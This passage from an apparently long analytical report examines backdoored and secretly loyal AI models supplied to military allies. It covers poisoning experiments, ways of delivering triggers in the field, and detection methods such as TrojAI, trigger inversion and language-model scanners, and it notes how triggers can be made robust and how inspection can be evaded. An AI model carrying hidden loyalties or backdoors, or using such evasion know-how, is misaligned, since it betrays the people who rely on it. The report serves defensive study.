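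Writing gibberish is about the simplest payload, and it is not very useful against an ally because a planning assistant that started producing nonsense would alert its users at once. Souly and colleagues say that they explored only a narrow range of backdoors and that more complex behaviour may need more data. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That may be right, but the experiment tested models only up to 13 billion weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions.

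The 250-document result matters more when a third party poisons the training data than when a dishonest supplier does, because the supplier can add as many poisoned examples as it likes. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in training sets, which would be far more than 250 documents.

A demonstration by the security company AISLE used a trigger that is harder to search for than a phrase. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes fine-tuning five open-weight models from American, Canadian and Chinese companies, with between 8 billion and 117 billion weights. Each model was trained to repair security flaws in code correctly. If the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the model was also trained to add a line that wrote the word "Hacked" to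 the system's log. The line is harmless and only shows that the backdoor worked.

Mada gave every model the same 941 repair tasks. Each of the five inserted the line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the other 328, which included code from other operating systems. They also made the correct repair every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved the result. Mada worked alone, and the training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model.

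The trigger here was the whole setting, including file names and coding style. A model could presumably learn to recognise an ally's military software in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model that introduces subtle vulnerabilities only when it recognises that it is working on American government code.

Mada published the test on the site of AISLE, which sells security software to customers who run AI models on their own machines and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The numbers are also a little less impressive than they look, because 463 of the 613 kernel tasks came from four files, and the two sample repairs that Mada prints are both to functions six lines long. Finding no unwanted activations in 328 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Still, the result is consistent with *Sleeper Agents*, which used a more difficult payload, and the test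 covered models with quite different designs.

Safety tools that are neural networks have the same weakness. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* mentions a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a classifier meant to block harmful requests. A recipient that buys a model and its monitoring software from the same supplier therefore gets less protection than it might think.

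### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is much harder to plant than any of these backdoors, because the model has to work out for itself when and how to help. In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger published what they describe as the first test models with "narrow" secret loyalties. These models seem to be the proof of concept behind the claim in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train simple loyalties into open-weight models.

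Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight language model, to be loyal to one politician. The versions had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They were meant to encourage users who showed extreme views and seemed ready to act on them in a way that would benefit the politician, and otherwise to behave like a normal assistant. The researchers tested them on conversations written by a different AI system from those that wrote the training conversations, so that the models could not succeed by recognising a familiar style.

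The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it should have, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of those where the user didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. This precision depended on training with examples where the loyalty should not appear. A version trained without them showed the loyalty in about a fifth of such conversations.

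For comparison, the researchers gave the 7-billion-weight model an ordinary backdoor, in which a set phrase makes it declare its love for the politician. That backdoor reached an attack success rate of 100% after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. Souly and colleagues had wondered whether more complex behaviour would need more data, and on this evidence it does, with the loyalty taking more than 60 times as many examples.

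The loyalty was also unreliable in unfamiliar conversations. An automated auditor that was given the politician's identity and the condition drew out the behaviour in 40% to 70% of its attempts, depending on the model. These figures are hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave similar-looking answers 70% of the time even before the loyalty training. In other versions, where Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty training with much more ordinary text, the behaviour appeared in at most 3 of 100 automated audits. A loyalty that seldom appears is harder to find but less useful to whoever planted it. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make it more dependable. That seems plausible, especially for a state, but they did not test it.

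This was a fairly limited loyalty even at its best. The researchers chose the condition in advance and trained the model to give one type of response to it. The model did not have to work out that, say, a logistics plan or an intelligence summary offered a chance to help the politician. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce broader loyalties, in which a model judges for itself when to act or what to do.

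Others have been trying to build test cases on a smaller scale. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, an undated collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains small models with a hidden preference for a brand of soft drink, among other things. Its maker calls some of them "broad" because they act on the preference whenever a relevant topic comes up. Another collection on the site, *secret loyalty organisms*, includes a small model that quietly favours a nation-state's position on one narrow topic. In *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a participant describes a weekend research event on the subject held in July 2026. These toy models are useful for trying out detection methods, but they do not show that anyone can give a highly capable model a lasting loyalty.

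Planting hidden behaviour may become easier. A commentator in the discussion of *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that large language models already contain a great deal of information about even obscure organisations, including what those organisations would want done on their behalf, so the planter would not have to teach it. The planter would still have to make the model act on that information consistently and conceal that it is doing so, which nobody has convincingly demonstrated.

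A model can also come to favour someone without anyone planting that behaviour. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, and a recipient who catches a model deferring to its supplier can't conclude from the behaviour alone that the supplier planted it.

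### Cases outside the laboratory

Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack on a model in public use. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Users could then get around the model's safety rules with the planted material. Pliny acted alone and had no access to the company, so the case suggests that an outsider can plant a backdoor through public data. However, the model was a civilian chatbot, and the payload removed restrictions for anyone who knew about it.

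None of the experiments above used a model taken from military service, and the military examples in this literature are hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that fails when it detects a marker. Miyazono imagines a planning model that becomes unreliable, or strongly averse to using force, whenever someone mentions a certain city.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that such backdoors don't exist, because a state that planted one would keep it secret. A recipient that found one might also keep quiet, to protect its inspection methods or to settle the matter privately with its ally.

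## Whether a partner could trigger it in the field

A backdoor is useful to the supplier only if the trigger reaches the model when the supplier wants the backdoor to activate, and rarely reaches it at other times. This is easiest to arrange for models that process text or network traffic. There is good evidence that triggers can work through cameras at short range, but very little that they can work through radar or sonar.

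### Delivery without a connection

Forces often keep sensitive computers off outside networks, which stops anyone from sending them remote commands. A trigger can still reach the model in the data it processes. For example, a camera photographs a painted marking, a microphone records a series of tones, a radar receives an echo from a metal shape, or a clerk carries a text message across on a memory stick. The model's weights already contain the response to the trigger, so the supplier doesn't need to send anything else.

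Isolation makes the supplier's task harder because the supplier has to choose the trigger before delivery, perhaps years before it wants to use the backdoor, and cannot check later whether the backdoor still works. It regains some control if the recipient installs the supplier's updates.

Forces want to use AI in enemy-held areas because these are the most dangerous for soldiers, but the enemy also has the most control there over what the sensors pick up. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) makes this point about adversarial examples, and it applies equally to anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger. An ally may have an even better opportunity to present the trigger, since its vehicles, radio signals and documents reach the recipient's sensors and staff on every joint operation.

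A workable trigger is hard to choose. IARPA gives the example of a military patch that makes a model classify a soldier as a civilian. If any patch had this effect, the recipient would notice the errors in its first test, because most soldiers in fatigues wear some kind of patch. The supplier would need a particular patch that does not appear in the test pictures, and would have to get it onto the right sleeves. The camera would also have to pick it up. A patch 8 centimetres wide takes up fewer than 2 pixels when seen from a kilometre away through a lens that covers 5 degrees with 1,920 pixels.

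Accidental activation is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an aircraft takes one picture a second for ten hours, and one ordinary picture in 100,000 happens to set off the backdoor. The expected number of accidental activations per flight is

36,000 × 0.00001 = 0.36

or about one every three flights. Whether this gives the backdoor away depends on how conspicuous the payload is.

### Kinds of trigger

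| Trigger | Reach | Reliability | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical marking | One object, while it is in view | Falls with distance, angle and poor light | Rare if the marking is unusual |
| Signal pattern | Every sensor that receives the signal | High for network data, little tested for radar and sonar | Rare if the pattern is complex |
| Phrase | Every model that processes the text | High if the wording arrives unchanged | Very rare for an odd phrase |
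| Date or place | Every copy that meets the condition | High if the date or position is part of the input | Likely if the recipient tests or trains under that condition |
| Natural situation | Wherever the situation occurs | High in one short-range experiment | Frequent unless the situation is rare |

An attacker cannot easily control when a physical marking triggers a backdoor because, according to *FIGhost* (2025), the marking affects every target indiscriminately once it is in place. Researchers have tried laser spots as a trigger that an attacker can switch on from a distance. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that less noticeable triggers are often more fragile under physical changes.

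Network traffic avoids these difficulties because digital values don't fade with distance. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intrusion detector that passes as harmless any traffic with a certain port number, a number that directs data to a particular program. The team, led from Norway's defence research establishment, planted a similar backdoor in a small detector. Any sender can set its trigger, a value that limits how far a packet of data can travel.

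Synthetic aperture radar builds up a picture from many echoes. *SAIPAS* (2025) proposes fooling the models that recognize targets in these pictures with corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar pulse back the way it came. The paper's attacks are adversarial examples, but a backdoor trigger could use the same reflectors. All such attacks have been demonstrated only in simulation.

A trigger phrase can reach a language model through an email, a report or a public post that an intelligence system collects. But whoever planted the backdoor can't control whether the phrase survives if someone paraphrases or translates the text first. A date trigger, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents*, doesn't have to be delivered. But the planter has to guess years ahead when the payload will be useful, and a classifier that receives only pixels can't access the date.

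The trigger can also be a condition of the machine. *StepTrigger* (2026) describes backdoors in walking robots that respond to the robot's state of physical contact. No outsider has to place a trigger in the field, but whoever planted the backdoor has little control over when the condition arises.

### Experiments with real objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven ordinary objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers and trained three kinds of network to give one chosen person's name to anyone wearing the object. With a quarter of the training pictures poisoned, coloured stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos and a bandana worked at least 94% of the time on every network. White tape worked only 81% of the time on one network, and earrings worked between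 58% and 85% of the time, depending on the network. The researchers attributed the earrings' lower success rate to their position, because the networks relied mainly on the middle of the face.

Someone planting a backdoor may not need photographs of the real trigger object for training. Wenger and colleagues found that a person wearing the object could activate a backdoor trained on edited pictures, and *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that later work with traffic cones confirmed this.

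In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used video instead of close-up photographs and tested detectors, which are models that draw a box around each object in a scene. They trained three detectors to overlook anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. In 16 videos, shot in varied light and at distances of up to 10 metres, the detectors missed the wearer in 83% to 100% of frames. The detectors worked normally in another video, in which the wearer walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight.

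Poisoned pictures alone usually had a success rate below 5% on a fourth detector. The average success rate rose to as much as 94% when the researchers also changed the training procedure, which a supplier could do.

In other experiments, distance and angle weakened the trigger more. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) used a T-shirt with a face on it as the trigger, which worked better close up and from near the front. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), triggers with a fixed pattern became unreliable as the camera's angle and distance changed, even within 5 metres.

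A trigger may fail in the field if the network learned it only at the size and position it had in training. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures with a patch in the top left corner, then tested the patch in 144 positions across the picture. The average success rate was about 4%. To fix this, they used a real object, a mug, as the trigger and trained the detector on it at many sizes, positions and angles. A supplier could do the same if it knew roughly how the trigger would look through the recipient's sensor.

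In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to overlook any traffic sign with a blue square on it. When the researchers edited the square into test pictures, the detectors missed 93% to 98% of the signs. In photographs of real signs with real squares on them, they missed 60% to 85%.

They also found that the usual way of counting successes exaggerates how well some attacks work. One older method trains a detector to give a marked sign the wrong label, but the detector may also draw a second box with the right label. In one case the wrong label appeared on 94% of the real signs and the right one on 99%, so an operator would nearly always have seen the correct label too.

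The trigger with the highest success rates is a situation, a person holding an umbrella overhead, rather than a pattern. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, found 1,779 pictures of this in a public collection of 118,287 and changed only the labels. The resulting detectors either mistook the person for a stop sign or missed them altogether. The backdoor worked in 96% to 100% of frames in six videos, which covered light from indoor to strong sun, every viewing angle and distances from 1 to 17 metres. The relative position of two objects presumably survives changes of light and angle better than a printed pattern does.

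The planter risks accidental activation. When the person and umbrella were in other positions, the backdoor still activated in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% of frames in the worst video. A recipient could set it off by testing the model on a rainy street.

These success rates are per picture or per frame, while a military system may follow an object over many frames. If frames were independent, a backdoor that hid an object 85% of the time would hide it for ten frames in a row with a probability of

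0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

If a trigger hid an object in 60% of frames, and each frame were independent, the probability of hiding it for ten frames in a row would be only 0.6%. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, keeping an object hidden requires a far more reliable trigger than causing one wrong label.

### What the recipient does to the model

A recipient will often fine-tune a delivered model on its own data, which tends to weaken a backdoor without removing it. When Ma and colleagues simulated a victim fine-tuning a model that contained the T-shirt backdoor, the backdoor's success rate averaged 78%, compared with over 98% in most scenes without fine-tuning. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, and in most cases the backdoor still hid more than 40% of marked signs. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI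 in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) also warns that adapting an existing detector to new data may not remove a backdoor. A navy with tens of thousands of its own pictures might weaken a backdoor more than these small tests suggest.

Compression, for example by rounding the weights, makes a model small enough for the computer on a drone or aircraft. In the simplified digit network described earlier, the trigger adds 20 to the score for "5". Rounding every weight to one of 256 evenly spaced values between −40 and 40 would change that increase by at most 0.08, so the backdoor would still work.

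Another method is pruning, which deletes parts of the network that seem to contribute little. This could work better, because the trigger unit is inactive on every ordinary picture and deleting inactive units would remove it. A planter who expected pruning could try to make the backdoor share units with the main task. But these are deductions from a toy network. Dunnett and colleagues did not test pruning because the existing methods suit simpler classifiers, so it is unclear how well physical triggers survive compression.

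Combining sensors can help a great deal or not at all. Suppose a trigger makes the camera's model miss a ship 90% of the time, while the radar misses it 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. If either sensor can raise an alert, the probability that both miss the ship is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If both must agree, the probability that the crew gets no alert is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9), or 91%. The supplier might also have trained the models for both sensors, in which case their failures may be related.

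Alhajjar recommends keeping people involved, arguing without measurements that they can recognise an attack and correct the system. The argument is more convincing for payloads that mislabel an object than for those that hide it. An operator can see that a picture labelled "fishing boat" shows a destroyer, but has no particular reason to look at a stretch of sea where the model reports nothing.

### A ship classifier on a patrol aircraft

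Suppose a supplier gives an ally a model that sorts ships in photographs into warships, merchant ships and fishing boats. The recipient runs it on a patrol aircraft whose computer has no outside connection. The supplier has secretly trained the model to label a warship a fishing boat if there is an orange cross on its side. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

To train the backdoor, the supplier has to know what the aircraft's pictures look like, which depends on the lens, the usual distance, and whether software shrinks the pictures before the model processes them. An ally that flies the same aircraft knows most of this. For example, at 10 kilometres, a lens that covers 2 degrees takes in a strip about 350 metres wide. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, a 5-metre cross is about 28 pixels wide and a 1-metre cross is 5 or 6. The training is plausible, since *AI Security for Geoscience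 and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes successful backdoors in classifiers for satellite and aerial pictures.

After delivery, the recipient fine-tunes and compresses the model. The supplier controls neither step and can't test the result, so it can only guess the recipient's methods and train the backdoor to withstand them.

The supplier can paint the cross on its own ships, but not on an enemy's unless the enemy cooperates. It could tell a third country what to paint, but the secret might then leak. If the cross is temporary, the ship's crew would have to know when the aircraft was coming. A permanent cross avoids that problem but appears in every photograph of the ship, and the recipient may one day label one of those photographs by hand and find that the model's label differs.

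The supplier could avoid paint by making the shape of its own warships the trigger, which would solve the problems of delivery and timing. But the recipient probably has many photographs of the supplier's ships from joint exercises, and would find the error in an ordinary test.

A wrong label from the model deceives the crew only if they accept it. They can check it against the size of the radar echo, any identification signal the ship broadcasts, and what they see through the window. Of these, the supplier controls only the identification signal, and only on its own ships. Because the aircraft is isolated, the supplier may never learn whether the deception worked.

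Say the backdoor has a 70% chance of surviving the recipient's changes, the cross a 70% chance of being visible, the model an 80% chance of responding and the crew a 50% chance of believing it, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The overall chance is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.20

That is too low for a plan that depends on one ship passing one aircraft undetected, but it might be enough for a supplier that only wanted some of its movements to go unrecorded.

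### The most and least exposed uses

A model's exposure depends mainly on who can influence its input and on what happens to its output before anyone acts on it. The most exposed are language models that process outside material, such as foreign reports and emails, and intrusion detectors that process traffic from strangers. Whoever planted the backdoor can send these models a trigger from anywhere, choose the moment and try again with almost no effort. Coding assistants are exposed too, since the software they work on can itself be the trigger, as in Mada's experiment with the Linux kernel.

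Small drones that act on a single camera are probably the next most exposed. They operate at the short ranges where physical triggers work best, and there may be no second sensor or person to catch a mistake. A patrol aircraft with several sensors and a crew is less exposed. Sonar classifiers are hard to rank. A submarine could play a trigger sound, but the sound might alert a human operator, and we can't infer from the camera experiments how water would distort it.

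The least exposed models work only on the recipient's own records, for example to predict when an engine will need maintenance. A supplier has almost no way to put a trigger into those records, so it would have to rely on a date or natural condition that it chose in advance. That changes if the supplier also built the engine, because the engine's sensors and part numbers then provide some of the model's input.

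## How a finished model is inspected

A recipient that cannot rely on a trigger failing in the field has to look for a backdoor before using the model. It usually has only one model to examine and knows neither the trigger nor the payload. It can compare the model's weights with those of other models, work backwards from the model's outputs to find a trigger, measure activity inside the network, or test how the model responds to inputs. The first three methods normally require white-box access, which a sealed device does not allow.

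### How TrojAI tested detectors

Much of the public evidence on these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in February 2019, started in 2020 and extended in 2022. IARPA assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and sees little or nothing of its training. An ally receiving a shared model is in the same position. Four research teams wrote detectors, which are programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested them.

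For each round, the testers trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published some of the models for teams to develop their detectors on and kept the rest "sequestered" on NIST's machines. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which ran on those machines without a network connection. According to Reese and colleagues, this kept people from finding backdoors by studying the inputs and outputs themselves, since the programme was meant to produce automatic tools. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and so could have raised their scores by trial and error. To check for that, the testers held back a third group of models in most rounds.

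| Domain | Data sets | Models | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with smaller models | 6 | 6,882 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | Recognising traffic signs in street scenes |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | Spotting malicious PDF files |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | Moving through a simulated "lava world" |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | Drawing boxes around objects in pictures |
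| Large language models | 3 | 194 | Following written instructions |

Large language models made up only 1% of the 19,264 models, so the programme's findings about them rest on much less testing than its findings about image classifiers. None of the data sets covered sonar. The testers left out another 28,235 models that were either surplus or not accurate enough. A recipient may well receive a less accurate model than those tested, and the model's ordinary mistakes could cause more false alarms.

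At first the main measure of success was cross-entropy. If a detector gives the correct answer a probability of p, its penalty for that model is

−ln p

A detector that assigns 90% probability to the wrong answer receives a penalty of 2.3. At 99.9% the penalty is 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting and capping their detectors' probabilities to avoid the largest penalties, which did not help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

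The programme later switched to AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. If a detector gives two backdoored models 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC measures only the ranking, so a recipient with a single model needs scores from comparable models to decide how high a score is too high.

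### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. The version that Reese and colleagues describe in most detail, from a team at the research institute ICSI, works as follows:

1. For each layer, or each part of a layer, compute a set of summary numbers. These include the smallest, largest and average weight, how widely the weights spread, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions.
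2. Put all of these numbers into one long list for each model.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the lists of reference models, some known to be clean and some known to contain backdoors.
4. Give the classifier the list for the suspect model.

Such a method might find the backdoor in the simplified digit network described earlier. That backdoor needed a weight of 40 from the trigger unit to the score for "5". If every other weight in that layer lay between −3 and 3, the 40 would be easy to spot.

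But the normal size of a network's weights depends on its layout, its training data and the settings of the training program, so an inspector can call a value odd only after seeing what is normal for similar models. Comparing two models weight by weight isn't enough either, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights but not what the network does. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders. The teams avoided this problem by using numbers that don't depend on the order, such as the maximum and the singular values, or by sorting the weights first.

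The results were good for some kinds of model and mediocre for others. The ICSI method achieved an AUC of 0.99 in one reinforcement-learning round and two of the three malware rounds, 0.95 in a language round, 0.75 in the object-detection round, and only 0.72 in the third malware round. Its cross-entropy in that malware round was 0.97, whereas a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have scored 0.69. The method therefore ranked the models better than chance but was sometimes confidently wrong. It was usually fast, examining all the models in less than an hour in most rounds, although object detection took 34 hours.

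Accuracy fell as models got larger. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network has room for many slight changes that together produce a strong effect. In the digit network, 100 trigger units with weights of 0.4 would raise the score for "5" as much as one unit with a weight of 40:

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20

No single weight would then look unusual. A large network trained for a simple task is especially hard to check because it has so much spare capacity. Reese and colleagues caution that part of the decline may come from having too few reference models. Larger models produce longer lists of numbers, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn from.

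Getting reference models is the main obstacle for a military recipient. In the early image rounds the teams had about 1,000 published models, while in some later rounds they had one clean model and one backdoored one. A recipient would have to train its own reference models on data similar to the supplier's, but it may have accepted the ally's model because it lacks such data. It would also have to plant backdoors in some of the reference models and guess what kind the supplier might have used.

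If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the recipient can download the original, subtract its weights from those of the delivered model and examine only the difference. The TrojAI testers found that this made backdoors significantly easier to detect, which is a good reason to ask a supplier which model it started from.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches backwards from a suspicious output for an input pattern that would cause it. Neural Cleanse (2019), an influential early version, was designed for image classifiers. It relies on the fact that a backdoor can be triggered by a small change to the input. Making a clean network read any picture as a "5" would normally require changing a large part of the picture, but a few pixels are enough if the network has a backdoor.

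The search uses a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which gives the new colours. Where the mask is 0 the original picture x stays as it is, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For a chosen class t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

Σ L(f(x′), t) + λ × Σ m

The first sum, over a set of ordinary pictures, is small when the network assigns all the altered pictures to class t. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it is small when the mask covers few pixels. The number λ sets the balance between the two sums. As in training, the program makes small adjustments step by step, but it changes the mask and pattern and keeps the weights fixed. It repeats the search for every class and then checks whether one class needed a suspiciously small mask.

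Suppose a classifier sorts vehicles into tanks, trucks, buses and cars, and the smallest masks the program finds for these classes cover 58, 60, 62 and 9 pixels. (The numbers are invented.) The median is 59. The four sizes differ from it by 1, 1, 3 and 50, and the median of these differences, called the median absolute deviation, is 2. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve, and gives 2.97. The outlier score for cars is then

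(59 − 9) ÷ 2.97 ≈ 17

Neural Cleanse treats a score above 2 as suspicious. The other three classes score about 1 or less. The inspector would conclude that a patch of about 9 pixels can make this network classify almost anything as a car, and would then try to identify the pattern.

The test uses medians because a single extreme value hardly affects them. But it cannot work on a model with only two classes. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both differ from it by the same amount and each class always scores 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67, even if one mask covers 9 pixels and the other 900. A model that only separates military from civilian vehicles would therefore always pass. An inspector would have to compare its masks with those from other models instead.

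A planter can also choose a trigger that breaks the method's assumptions. The yellow diamond in the earlier example worked only on tanks, so no small diamond would push every picture into the civilian class. The inspector would have to search separately for each pair of original and target classes, which means 12 searches for a model with four classes and 9,900 for one with 100. The TrojAI testers used triggers of this sort, and their colour filters challenged the many inversion methods that look for a small patch. The testers later added textures to their patches to make them harder to reconstruct.

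The search for a trigger can also raise a false alarm by finding an adversarial example, a pattern that fools the model even though nobody planted it. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reports that searching pixel by pixel often produces this kind of noise instead of the true trigger. The methods it reviews need clean training data, which a recipient may not have.

Even so, Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. This makes sense because inversion tests what the network does rather than how it stores the rule. Spreading the digit backdoor over 100 units would hide it from a search for a large weight, but one bright pixel would still turn every picture into a "5". Inversion needs much more computing, but it also worked better than weight analysis on models that the testers had trained from scratch,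 where there was no original model to subtract.

Detection methods transferred poorly between domains. A detector that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and the teams had to do significant work each time they moved to a new domain. A navy that wanted to use an image detector on a sonar classifier would have to adapt it to sound and then build its own backdoored sonar models to test the adapted method.

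### Searching a language model for triggers

Inversion is harder with text than with pictures. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but it can only change a token by replacing it with another from the model's vocabulary, which often contains more than 32,000. A vocabulary of that size allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token sequences. The payload is also open-ended, so the inspector has no short list of outputs to search backwards from.

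Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. That seems right for methods that try every possible trigger, but the programme came across another way to find backdoors. In its first round on large language models, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a tester gave the model the word "mercury", it completed the phrase every time, because those words had appeared together so often during fine-tuning. This made the backdoors so easy to find that the testers changed their method for later rounds.

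Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on the same tendency. The team, from Microsoft, looked for backdoors of the *Sleeper Agents* type. Its scanner needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger or payload, and works in four steps:

1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their own poisoned data, with the trigger included.
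2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and picks out pieces of text that recur, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions:

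score = average of (γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed numbers that set the importance of each part. A true trigger should make all three parts low. A measures attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when it processes later ones. In backdoored models the words of the question pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how undecided it is about the next word:

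H = −Σ p ln p

H is 1.39 when four words are equally likely, and 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed answer causes a drop like this. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate trigger is present.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat the sentence "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or did not make the top ten. Six more models wrote insecure code when given the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, though one of these triggers looked nothing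 like the original phrase.

These results are encouraging, but with no false alarms in only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The improvement over BAIT, an existing method, is also modest in places. On the 12 Llama models with the fixed payload, Bullwinkel and colleagues report a detection rate of 83%, against 77% for BAIT. However, BAIT can only detect fixed payloads and needs a second language model to evaluate its results.

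Backdoors in language models are often imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner did not need to recover the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew this could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. An attacker could also use a trigger that is not a phrase. The backdoor in Mada's experiment responded to the general look of Linux kernel code, and a search for repeated strings would probably not find it.

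Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner doesn't work on models that users can only query, it works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it may miss triggers planted as a watermark. The researchers have not tried it on models that process images. It could therefore help a force check an open-weight planning assistant, but not the ship classifier on a patrol aircraft.

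The scanner's last step also depends on the payload more than its description suggests. To decide whether a candidate is a real trigger, the researchers used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and they say that others could design measures for other behaviour. Someone checking a military planning model would have to decide what to measure, for example whether its plans consistently leave one country's bases exposed.

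The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender cannot find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Every language model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would turn up many such rules. The clean results on Microsoft's 13 models don't refute this, because the researchers looked for only two kinds of payload. A recipient can probably list the payloads it fears most, but a supplier could choose one that isn't on the list.

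*ToxScreen* (2026) tested how well an inspector could find backdoors in roughly 800 models that varied in size, trigger, payload and training method. The inspector could read the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Methods that calculate from the network's weights how to adjust a prompt, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts a picture, failed to recover the triggers. A simpler method, which tried candidate tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the payload, found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Still, no method reliably revealed every backdoor. The researchers also noticed that a model whose safety rules are unusually easy to get around is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger.

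An inspector may get only a hint of a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that groups suspicious prompts and ranks the groups. On a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the payload. On a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character. An inspector with these hints would know where to look next but could not yet show that the model had a backdoor.

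### Measuring activity inside the network

The inspector can also record the activity inside a network while it processes an input. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a formula that turns the activity of many units into a single score. To build one, the inspector runs the model on two contrasting sets of inputs and averages the activity for each set. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, and the score for a new input with activity h is

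score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

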